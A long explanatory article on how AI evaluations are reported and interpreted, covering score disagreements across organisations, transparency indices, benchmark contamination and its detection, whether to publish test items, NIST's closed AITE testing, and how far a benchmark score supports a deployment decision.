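When a reasoning model doesn't let users set the temperature, leaving that field blank may be the only accurate option. But the check doesn't cover prompts, so some of the 3.5% that passed may be impossible to reproduce.

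### How often organisations disagree

When more than one party had reported a score, Reuel and colleagues checked whether the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 percentage points for accuracy. They found disagreement in 7.2% of cases by one count and 51.9% by another.

The lower figure is a share of model-benchmark pairs. Of about 900 pairs with scores from several parties, about 65 differed by more than the threshold on at least one metric. But scores can be compared only if they use the same metric. HELM's MMLU-Pro score for GPT-4o, for example, is stored under "COT correct", for answers given after step-by-step reasoning, rather than under plain accuracy.

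The 51.9% figure covers only the 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark and metric. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than the threshold. The 181 cases can cover at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 of the 900 pairs had no comparable scores, and the 7.2% figure counts all of those as agreement. The 51.9% figure is therefore the better measure of how often comparable scores disagree, although it comes from a small and unusual part of the database.

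Some of the 94 disagreements may be due to chance, especially on small benchmarks. Suppose two organisations honestly test a model that has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly.

| Questions | Chance that the two scores differ by more than 5 points |
|---|---|
| 30 | 63% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 198 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

These are the highest chances possible at 80% accuracy. If both organisations use the same questions and the model always gets some of them right, the scores will differ less. But the check compares the highest score with the lowest, so a false alarm becomes more likely as reports are added. With three honest reports on 100 questions, the chance rises to nearly 60%.

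Different set-ups can also move scores past the threshold. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* describes reruns of four benchmarks in which prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points. On one of them, MatSciBench, o4-mini's score fell from 74% to 38% without access to tools.

Other disagreements may involve different models. Reuel and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, for which Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the example doesn't include the size each organisation tested. Wrongly matched benchmark names could also create false disagreements or hide real ones. A warning on the website is therefore a good reason to compare two set-ups, but it doesn't show that anyone reported a wrong score.

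Although 98.2% of pairs have only one reporting party, well-known models are covered more widely. The database includes thousands of models, most of them probably too obscure for anyone to test twice, but 19 organisations had reported results for GPT-5, and 41% of the models with an MMLU-Pro score had one from at least two organisations. When only one party reports a result, it is usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks, so a second source is most lacking for agent benchmarks.

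### Three model reports

An auditor who reads the original documents avoids most of the problems with blanks. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM criteria to assess three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They let the companies comment before finalising the scores.

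The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. But 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one of the three reports, so each company could improve its reporting a lot by copying the others.

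None of the reports met the other seven. Every report lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but no sample question, so readers can't tell whether the test asks for simple facts or for plans.

All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems with laboratory procedures. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two gave human scores but no labelled intervals. OpenAI's report showed o3 and the older o1 both scoring 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. The test's makers later ran their recommended version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had hidden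 an improvement. (OpenAI could not have known the recommended version, which came out after its report.)

Reed and colleagues also added experts' scores to Google's results. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. This comparison makes the results much more informative, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

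Three reports are a small sample, and the auditors chose them partly because they were more detailed than most. STREAM didn't exist when the companies wrote the reports. All three auditors helped write STREAM, so they have some interest in showing that companies need it, though they publish their reasons for each score.

There seems to be no broad count from 2025 or 2026 of how often papers or model reports include confidence intervals. The three virology results come closest, but they are far too few to estimate a rate from.

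### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two people scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores and then discussed the rest.

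The index covers everything from training data to energy use, but several indicators are about evaluation.

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
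| Outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |

IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts for capability tests, but only IBM did so for risk tests. No indicator covers statistical uncertainty, so a company could get full marks without reporting any confidence intervals.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency. But they kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. For example, a company now had to publish both code and prompts before its tests counted as reproducible. In 2024 the companies submitted their own reports, but in 2025 six of the 13 did not. Some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before, but the 17-point fall also reflects a harder test.

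The researchers also measured how much a careful search can miss. They had an AI agent repeat the human searchers' work on the six companies without reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on eight. When the 13 companies saw their draft scores, they clarified, corrected or updated about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Some of that increase probably came from new information, but an auditor who doesn't ask the developer will clearly record some information as missing when it isn't.

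### Academic papers

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is a preregistered study of academic papers rather than company reports. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a research catalogue for papers dated from 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether the reasoning mode was on. About half of the abstracts (52.5%, 95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

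Gringras and Salahshoor also estimated how far the models in these papers were behind the best available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of overall capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers didn't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because authors who give dates are more likely to use new models, or because the estimated dates are too late, which would make the models in the other papers look further behind than they were. The models were behind in either case, but the size of the gap depends on the missing dates.

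### Why evaluators leave things out

Lack of time is the most innocent explanation, and one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to write a report for the index. Companies that wrote one and spent more time discussing their scores did considerably better. But the extra work may not be the cause, because companies that care about transparency are also more likely to volunteer. IBM and OpenAI both wrote their own reports, but IBM scored 95 and OpenAI scored 35. AI21 Labs published its code and prompts despite being much smaller than OpenAI.

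Effort also explains some gaps better than others. Recruiting experts for a human baseline can be slow and expensive, but recording the sampling temperature takes a few seconds. Evaluation Cards' guide says most of the gaps it finds take little effort to close.

Companies may also disclose only what helps them. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, which help to sell a model, but only four published risk results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies worry about lawsuits from customers whom those risks might harm. This is plausible, but Anthropic and OpenAI have a lot to lose in court, and both published risk results. Some companies may simply have done fewer risk tests.

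The type of customer seems to matter too. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask for details. But this is weak evidence, because the group has only four companies and their scores vary widely, with one at 95 and Amazon at 39. Even so, incentives are better supported as an explanation than lack of time, because the same companies found time to publish capability results but not the code behind them.

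Secrecy could explain some of the omissions from the three model reports. Reed and colleagues suggest that sample questions and elicitation details might help an attacker, and that elicitation methods might be commercially valuable, but these are guesses, and they did not ask the companies for their reasons. Neither reason explains omitting the number of questions in a public benchmark, or expert scores already in the benchmark's own paper.

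Finally, almost no company has to disclose any of this. Wan and colleagues note that disclosure tends to be highest where the law requires it, and all 13 companies publish their terms of use and the uses they forbid. Companies may also publish these terms because they offer protection if someone sues. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored about 11 points higher than those that didn't, but the code came out while the researchers were already scoring, and they doubt that it had affected disclosure. More open companies may have been more willing to sign.

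Penalties under the EU's AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, after all these auditors had collected their main data, so their findings can't show whether the penalties work. The Act requires little public disclosure from developers, so strict enforcement might mostly improve the documents that regulators see.

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that publication delays and limited access to models may explain why academic authors test old ones, but they did not test any explanation. They want journals to require a 13-item checklist and funders to make it a condition of grants. If a journal adopted the checklist, researchers could compare its papers from before and after. If most authors started giving the date as soon as an editor asked, they had probably left it out before mainly because nobody had asked for it.

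## What evaluators may withhold

The railway published ten of its 300 questions and kept the other 290 for future tests. Outsiders can't check whether those 290 have correct answers. But if the railway had published them all, the next chatbot it tested might have been trained on them. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities have another reason to withhold material, because detailed questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks could help someone carry out an attack.

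### How contamination happens

Developers train models on text from much of the web, so a published benchmark can end up in the training data by accident. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents this, but *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes four other routes to contamination that secrecy does not block. The examples here are invented.

| Route | Example from a railway test | What helps |
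|---|---|---|
| Direct | The questions, or reworded copies, are in the training data | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | The questions are private, but the timetables behind them are online | Write questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The model has to predict a delay that it has already read about | Ask about events after the end of training |
| Distributional | New questions follow the pattern of thousands of textbook exercises | Change names and numbers, and see whether the score falls |
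| Acquired | The model looks up the answer during the test | Isolate the test and read the transcripts |

Whether prior knowledge counts as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. The railway's test is about working out journey times, so knowing the timetable by heart counts as contamination.

Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to report the status of each route as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. Outsiders will often have to report "unknown" because they can't search a commercial model's training data. The evaluator should then say whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. Of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, only 5% fully reported how the evaluator had controlled direct contamination, and none covered all five routes. The two people who classified the documents often disagreed, so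 the percentages are rough.

### How much it can raise a score

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's public training data for "semantic duplicates", which pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming benchmark. Developers' usual filters mostly look for matching text, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

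They then measured the effect on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They split 250 problems in half and wrote four variants of each problem in one half. They trained three models twice, once on 10,000 examples that included these 500 variants and once on 10,000 examples without them. The table shows how much higher the models scored when trained with the variants, after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Gain on the half with variants | Gain on the other half |
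|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The models improved by 10 to 11 points even on problems whose variants they had never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues call this amount of contamination realistic because each duplicated problem had four variants per 10,000 training examples, which matches their estimate for MBPP. But MBPP's exercises are short and common, and the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR problems in the Olmo data they searched. They also duplicated 125 problems together, so variants made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment shows that contamination can raise scores this much, but not that it usually does.

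Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found a much narrower effect when they put copies of the MATH benchmark's test set into the training data of small models of up to 344 million parameters. Ten copies made little difference to the scores, but about 100 raised them sharply. Scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had only memorised the solutions. The models in the MuSR experiment were at least 20 times larger and trained on varied versions with worked reasoning, which may be why they learned something that carried over to new problems.

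### How evaluators look for it

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators add to its files. Developers can filter out training documents that contain it, and outsiders can check whether a finished model can reproduce it. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reproduce the string from the benchmark BIG-bench.

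Reproducing the string doesn't prove that either model saw the questions, because people also put the string in blog posts about evaluation. Google reportedly filters out text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not the string is there, so a post with only the string could get through. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have seen the questions, since people often copy them without it.

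*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, attaches a canary string to every private item and publishes the same string in its public repository. If a model reproduces the string although its developer never had access to the repository, the private items have probably leaked. But because the repository is public, it would be hard to show that a developer had never collected it. A separate string used only on the private items would make a leak much easier to recognise.

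Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on public and private items. This works well if the model has memorised the public answers, but less well if it has learned from variants. In the MuSR experiment, the variants raised scores on the first half by 13 to 17 points but widened the gap between the two halves by only 3 to 6, so an evaluator who relied on the gap would miss most of the inflation.

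The two sets also have to be equally hard and large enough. If a model scores 86% on 200 public questions and 78% on 100 private ones, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also testing the model on a related benchmark, since a real improvement in ability should raise its score there too.

Other detectors look for signs of memory, such as a model finding the exact wording of a test item unusually predictable. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that when a detector finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the detector may be too weak. They give a formula for the smallest share of leaked items that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting:

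smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49/(e√m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. If e is 0.5, an audit of 200 items can reliably detect a leak only if it affects at least 35% of them. Detecting a 10% leak would take about 2,500 items. The formula is only a rough guide, because it proved unreliable in Shihab and colleagues' own tests with few items. An auditor also needs some items that the model has definitely seen and some that it definitely hasn't, which are hard to obtain for a commercial model. They cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues in which only 201 of 335 audits gave the correct answer.

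### The case for publishing every item

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, want evaluators to publish each item with the models' answers and scores. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A score is evidence of an ability only if the items measure that ability.
2. Bad items, shortcuts and contamination can leave the average score looking normal.
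3. To find these problems, people have to examine individual items and how many different models answered them.
4. Every evaluation already produces this information, but evaluators usually discard it once they have the average.
5. If evaluators publish it in a common format, researchers can combine results that no single group could afford to collect.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should publish this information whenever it is legal and ethical to do so. To show that this is feasible, they built a repository called OpenEval. An earlier version of their paper reported 10 million responses to 155,000 items, and the current version reports more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

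One of Jiang and colleagues' examples is bAbI, a benchmark of about 1,000 items meant to test simple deduction. In a typical item, the model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must name what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues looked for groups of items that the same models tended to get right, and found three that corresponded closely to the answers. One contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", another almost all the "wolf" items, and the third mostly "mouse" and "cat" items. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended to name. A model that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of the items right without any deduction, and the average score would not reveal this.

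The first three premises are convincing, but they show only that somebody should examine the items, not that everybody should be able to. The best reply is that the people who find mistakes are often not the ones an evaluator would have chosen. Researchers outside Apple pointed out that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Schaeffer and colleagues ran MATH's own reference solutions through lm-evaluation-harness and found that it marked about 30% of them as wrong. They could do this only because the solutions and the code were public.

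An evaluator can also publish the score for each item without the question. Outsiders could then make paired comparisons between models and find items that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones, which may be items where the answer key is wrong. They could have found the three groups in bAbI this way, though they would have needed the answers to explain them. Publishing item scores reveals so little that it seems a sensible minimum for most private tests.

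### The case for holding most of them back

In response to the worry about contamination, Jiang and colleagues argue that developers can filter out test items more easily if they know what the items are. This helps with exact copies, if the developer wants to remove them. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that all the filters they tried, used together, removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

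The AAIMES Network's post on reporting also favours openness by default, but makes an exception for test sets. Developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training, so the post argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the test to reduce this risk substantially. It does not specify an exact proportion.

The MuSR experiment supports this concern but casts doubt on the remedy. The researchers wrote variants of only half the problems, and scores on the other half still rose by about 10 points. Publishing half a benchmark could therefore have much the same effect on the private half. Publishing ten questions out of 300 is probably much safer, but the experiment doesn't show how many can be published safely. Testing a hosted model can also leak private questions, because the evaluator has to send them to the provider's servers.

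The two sides mainly disagree about how much to publish and when. Jiang and colleagues accept that evaluators may keep some items private or publish them after a delay. The railway could release this year's questions once it has replaced them, since passengers send in new ones every day. That would be much harder for a benchmark whose questions took experts months to write.

### A closed test at NIST

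NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant in its road map for AITE, the testing service that is open to anyone who accepts the rules but keeps its test data private. Data providers supply a task and an original dataset that others can't access, and learn how well leading models do the task. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. The arrangement could suit a hospital that wants to test models on records it can't publish.

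NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. In the early phases, it chooses data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how useful they are likely to be. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

The programme began with three tests and results from one model. All three ask a model to interpret images, as NIST's *AITE Overview* explains:

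| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, and warns against generalising from the few it has now. Its leaderboard lists each model, dataset, task and measure, with the score and its uncertainty. This is more than many developers publish, and one organisation runs every test in the same way.

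Outsiders can't read the questions or check the answer key. They also can't tell from the leaderboard whether many of the 641 quantum-dot trials come from the same few devices, which would make the score less certain than it looks. They have to trust NIST to find such problems and to make sure that no data provider has trained its own model on the data it supplied.

Outsiders could still learn something by submitting very simple programs. One that always gives the same answer would show how high a model can score without looking at the images, much as always answering "wolf" does on bAbI. NIST might not want to use its limited capacity on this, but it could run a few such programs itself and publish the scores. It would have to limit outside submissions, because someone who submitted thousands of programs could gradually work out the answers.

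### Different details for different readers

The AAIMES Network suggests that evaluators decide separately what to disclose to the public, to trusted bodies and to developers. The public should get enough to understand the result, but nothing that would help someone misuse a model. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including weaknesses they have to fix.

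Evaluators should decide separately who receives each kind of withheld material. For example, suppose an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards. The public report could give the general type of weakness and how often the method worked. The developer needs the method itself to fix the weakness, and a government institute may need it to check the fix. An institute may also need the questions used to measure dangerous knowledge so that it can check the test, but a developer that received those questions could train its next model on them, even by accident.

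When evaluators can't publish a test, they can offer substitutes:

| Substitute | What it lets readers do | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata: the number, type, language and origin of the items, and how people checked them | Judge whether the test suits its purpose | That the description is accurate and the answers are right |
| Synthetic examples: invented items that resemble the real ones | See the format and rough difficulty | That the real items are similar |
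| A hash of the test file | Confirm later that nobody has changed the file | That the test was any good to begin with |
| Controlled access for approved researchers | Rely on someone independent who has read the items | The choice of researchers, and that they keep the items secret |

Synthetic examples are more useful if the evaluator also reports how models score on them. If a model gets 90% on the examples and 40% on the real test, the examples are probably too easy to show readers what the test is like. For hazardous topics, an expert should check that the examples are harmless.

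If the railway published a separate hash for each answer, anyone could recover the whole answer key by hashing every number of minutes from 1 to 1,000. It should hash the complete file instead, or add a long random string to each answer before hashing it.

### When only a trusted party can rerun the test

The result of a private test can still be reproduced, but only by someone with access to the test. Ideally this would be a second organisation with the items, the code and the run record. If NIST repeated its own test and got the same score, that would rule out some accidental errors but not a wrong answer key. An AITE data provider already has the items, so it could check NIST's result if it could also run the model, though it might repeat its own mistakes in the key.

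The evaluator should say who can repeat the test, whether anyone has done so, and what they found. "Available to qualified researchers" means little if nobody has received access. An organisation that repeats the test should also be free to publish its disagreement, even if it can't reveal the questions.

Anyone can still attempt a replication. A passenger group could use the railway's published description to write 300 new questions about journey times and test the same two chatbots. If chatbot B scored higher again, the result would be better evidence for the railway's claim than a rerun of the original questions, because it wouldn't depend on those questions or their answer key. If chatbot A scored higher, the group couldn't tell whether the original questions were faulty or its own were different in some important way. Someone with access to both sets would have to compare them.

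## What a result supports and why it is not a certificate

If chatbot B also scored higher on the passenger group's new questions, the railway could be fairly confident that B is more accurate than A. It would still have to decide whether B is good enough for the public, and it couldn't do that from a score alone.

TAIRC gives the example of a tool that correctly summarises 92 of 100 public documents under controlled conditions. According to TAIRC, this result could justify more research, and perhaps a limited internal pilot in which staff check every summary against its source, but it doesn't by itself justify publishing summaries without citations, replacing trained staff, or letting the tool interpret eligibility rules.

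Suppose a benefits office has this result and wants to use the tool on its own guidance. To get from "the model scored 92%" to "the tool is fit for our use", it needs an argument like this:

1. The model summarised 92 of the 100 test documents correctly.
2. The documents and the scoring rule measure the ability that the office cares about.
3. The test conditions match the conditions of use.
4. The system that the office will use is the one that the evaluator tested.
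5. A score of 92% is high enough for this use.
6. Therefore the tool is fit for this use.

Good logs, confidence intervals and structured reports mostly support the first premise. Any of the next four can be false even if the 92% is exactly right.

### Do the items measure the ability?

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is meant to measure. Suppose the evaluator counted a summary as correct if it covered the document's main points. A summary that left out "you must apply within 28 days" could then pass. The 92% would be a fair measure of how well the tool covers main points, but the office needs to know whether the summaries keep every condition.

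In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined and measured its subject.

| What the benchmark or its paper included | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
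| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| At least some randomly sampled items | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested ideas such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most people would accept. The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers that only argued that their design captured what users want. The 16.0% is one of the few broad counts of how often researchers deal with uncertainty, but it covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not the reports that companies publish with their models.

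The percentages are approximate. Most papers had only one expert reviewer, and where two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a worked example. Its creators defined what they were testing, wrote new problems, and reported results over several runs. They noted that the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the score doesn't separate the two. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that its creators should have been clearer about how far it measures logical reasoning in general. A developer who cites a GSM8K score as proof that its model "can reason" is claiming much more than the test supports.

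Another way to check a benchmark is to see which other benchmarks it agrees with. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models, after dropping eight that were too easy or had formatting problems. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models similarly (convergent validity). A bias benchmark should agree less with a reasoning benchmark than with another bias benchmark (discriminant validity).

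BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, did badly on this check. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks. This matters because it is often the only bias result in a commercial model's release documents. (BBQ also has a separate bias score, which developers report less often.)

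Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues point out that this doesn't make them bad tests, because a word like "bias" can cover several things. But a developer that reports a good result on one of them has shown little about how its model would do on the others. Whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted their agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept.

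Benchmarks for knowledge and reasoning ranked the models in nearly the same order. They may measure the same thing, or stronger models may do better at everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, reading and arithmetic scores rise together because older children do better at both, even though the skills are different. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for overall model strength.

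### Does the test resemble the use?

External validity is the extent to which results from a test hold outside it. The benefits office's evaluator may have used clean text, while the real documents include scanned pages and tables. The Network recommends making the prompts, interaction style and task difficulty as close to real use as practical.

NIST's pilot study for its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) shows how much test conditions can matter. NIST (2025) tested applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent each application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal that suited their diet. The table gives example risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

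| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications because they had different tasks, but each application's score changed a lot with the type of test. Someone who saw only the model testing would have greatly overestimated the meal planner's risk in ordinary use and underestimated the risk of the other two.

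Some of the change comes from how NIST calculated the scores. The field-testing scores include the users' own ratings and a few extra questions for the annotators who read the conversations. On the five annotator questions that both types of test used, the TV guide's score rose only from 2.29 to 2.88, but the trip planner's still rose from 0.72 to 2.13 and the meal planner's fell from 6.30 to 2.84. NIST's fixed prompts for the meal planner included requests for hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease and for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and ordinary users probably make fewer requests like that. The published scores have no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could be noise.

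For all three applications, NIST's overall risk score equals the worst of the three results. That is a sensible precaution for a buyer who doesn't know which conditions will apply.

### Is the tested system the one in use?

Evaluators often test a model, but people use a system built around it. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* gives the example of GPT-5, which at its launch in August 2025 consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback versions, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI's main evaluations covered particular models, so a score for the reasoning model might not apply to questions that the router sent to the fast one.

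Other parts of a system can also lower its accuracy. Suppose the benefits office's tool first has to find the current version of a document. If it finds the right one 95% of the time, and summarises the right document correctly 92% of the time, only about 87% of its summaries will be correct. The evaluator who gave the model the right document every time would miss this drop in accuracy.

UK AISI lists separate guidance by Singapore's AI Safety Institute on testing whole systems. The guidance covers realistic test environments and ways to measure both the result and how the system reached it. Testing a whole system takes more work, and the results are harder to compare between organisations because each has built a different system. But the results are much more relevant to the organisation that will use the system.

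The system can also change after the test. TAIRC's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* warns that buyers may unknowingly compare suppliers' reports on different versions of a model, and that journalists may cite an old evaluation as evidence about a current service.

The office could protect itself by keeping its 100 documents and rerunning them after every update. Suppose eight summaries that used to be correct are now wrong, and none has improved. If the two versions were equally good, all eight changes would go the same way less than 1% of the time, so the office should investigate before using the tool again. This works only if the supplier announces updates or the office repeats the test on a schedule.

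### Is the score high enough?

A 90% threshold looks reasonable mainly because it is a round number. To justify a threshold, the office has to consider the consequences of mistakes and what would happen without the tool.

Suppose each summary saves £10 of staff time, and each wrong summary costs £200 on average in appeals and corrections. The tool then pays for itself only if fewer than 5% of its summaries are wrong (10/200), so it needs to be more than 95% accurate. Now suppose a member of staff checks every summary, which costs £4 and catches three quarters of the mistakes. The saving falls to £6, but each mistake now costs only £50 on average, so the tool can be wrong up to 12% of the time (6/50) and needs to be only 88% accurate.

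A score of 92% is too low for using the tool without checks but high enough for using it with them. However, the 95% interval for 92 correct answers out of 100 runs from 85% to 96%. That range includes both thresholds, so we can't tell from this test whether the tool meets either one. If the tool got 368 out of 400 right, which is also 92%, the interval would run from 89% to 94%. That result would support using the tool with checks and rule out using it without them.

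Costs in pounds leave out some of what matters. TAIRC distinguishes a summary that omits a minor detail from one that removes an eligibility restriction. Mistakes can also fall mostly on one group, which an average doesn't show. If 20 of the 100 documents were about disability benefits and six of the eight mistakes were in those, the tool would be only 70% accurate for disabled claimants and 97.5% accurate on everything else. The office could reasonably reject the tool for that reason, whatever its average accuracy.

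It helps to choose the threshold before running the test. According to UK AISI, France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. An evaluator who does this may find that no plausible score would change the decision, in which case the test isn't worth running.

### How programmes limit their own claims

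NIST's draft AI 800-2 has a practice, numbered 3.3, on reporting qualified claims. A qualified claim includes its own limits, so that people who copy it are more likely to copy them too. Here are two ways to report the same invented result:

- **Unqualified:** "The tool summarises government guidance with 92% accuracy."
- **Qualified:** "On 100 of the office's 2025 guidance documents, the September 2026 version of the tool kept every eligibility condition in 92 summaries (95% interval 85% to 96%). The test did not cover scanned documents. It supports a pilot in which staff check every summary, but not unchecked use."

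The second version is longer and less suited to advertising, but it contains most of what the office needs to judge the four premises.

Programmes also limit claims by restricting what their guidance covers. The Network lists several types of evaluation that its document excludes, each of which addresses a question that automated benchmarks usually leave unanswered.

| Excluded evaluation | Question for the benefits office |
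|---|---|
| Safeguard testing or red teaming | Can someone trick the tool into ignoring its rules? |
| Agentic evaluation | Can the tool carry out a long task, such as processing a whole claim? |
| Expert capability assessment | Would an experienced benefits adviser accept its work? |
| Propensity evaluation | How often does it hide its uncertainty when nobody asks? |
| Human uplift study | Do staff make better decisions with the summaries than without them? |
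| Open-world evaluation | How does it cope with messy tasks outside a test environment? |

The Network says automated evaluations are often best used alongside manual methods, for example as a first screening. For the benefits office, the uplift question may matter more than the 92%, because staff who used to read the full guidance might rely on the summaries and make more mistakes than before, even if the tool is fairly accurate. NIST will take comments on its uplift draft until 22 February 2027.

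NIST's warning against generalising from AITE's first few tests serves a similar purpose. PYMNTS reports that NIST also says publishing a result does not mean the government approves or endorses a product. Both warnings are necessary because a company whose model came first on the genome task could truthfully advertise that it had won a NIST test, although a hospital that wanted a chatbot for appointments would learn almost nothing from this.

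### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

People often use these words interchangeably, but some of them have precise meanings in ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard vocabulary for conformity assessment. Conformity assessment means showing that something meets specified requirements. The table paraphrases the standard's definitions of audit, certification and accreditation, and gives the ordinary meanings of the other terms.

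| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring or judging something, with or without a requirement to meet | Testing the tool on 100 documents |
| Audit | Collecting information and judging objectively how far something meets specified requirements | Checking whether the supplier tests every update, as its contract requires |
| Assurance | Justified confidence in a claim, or the work of providing it | All the evidence that persuades the office to rely on the tool |
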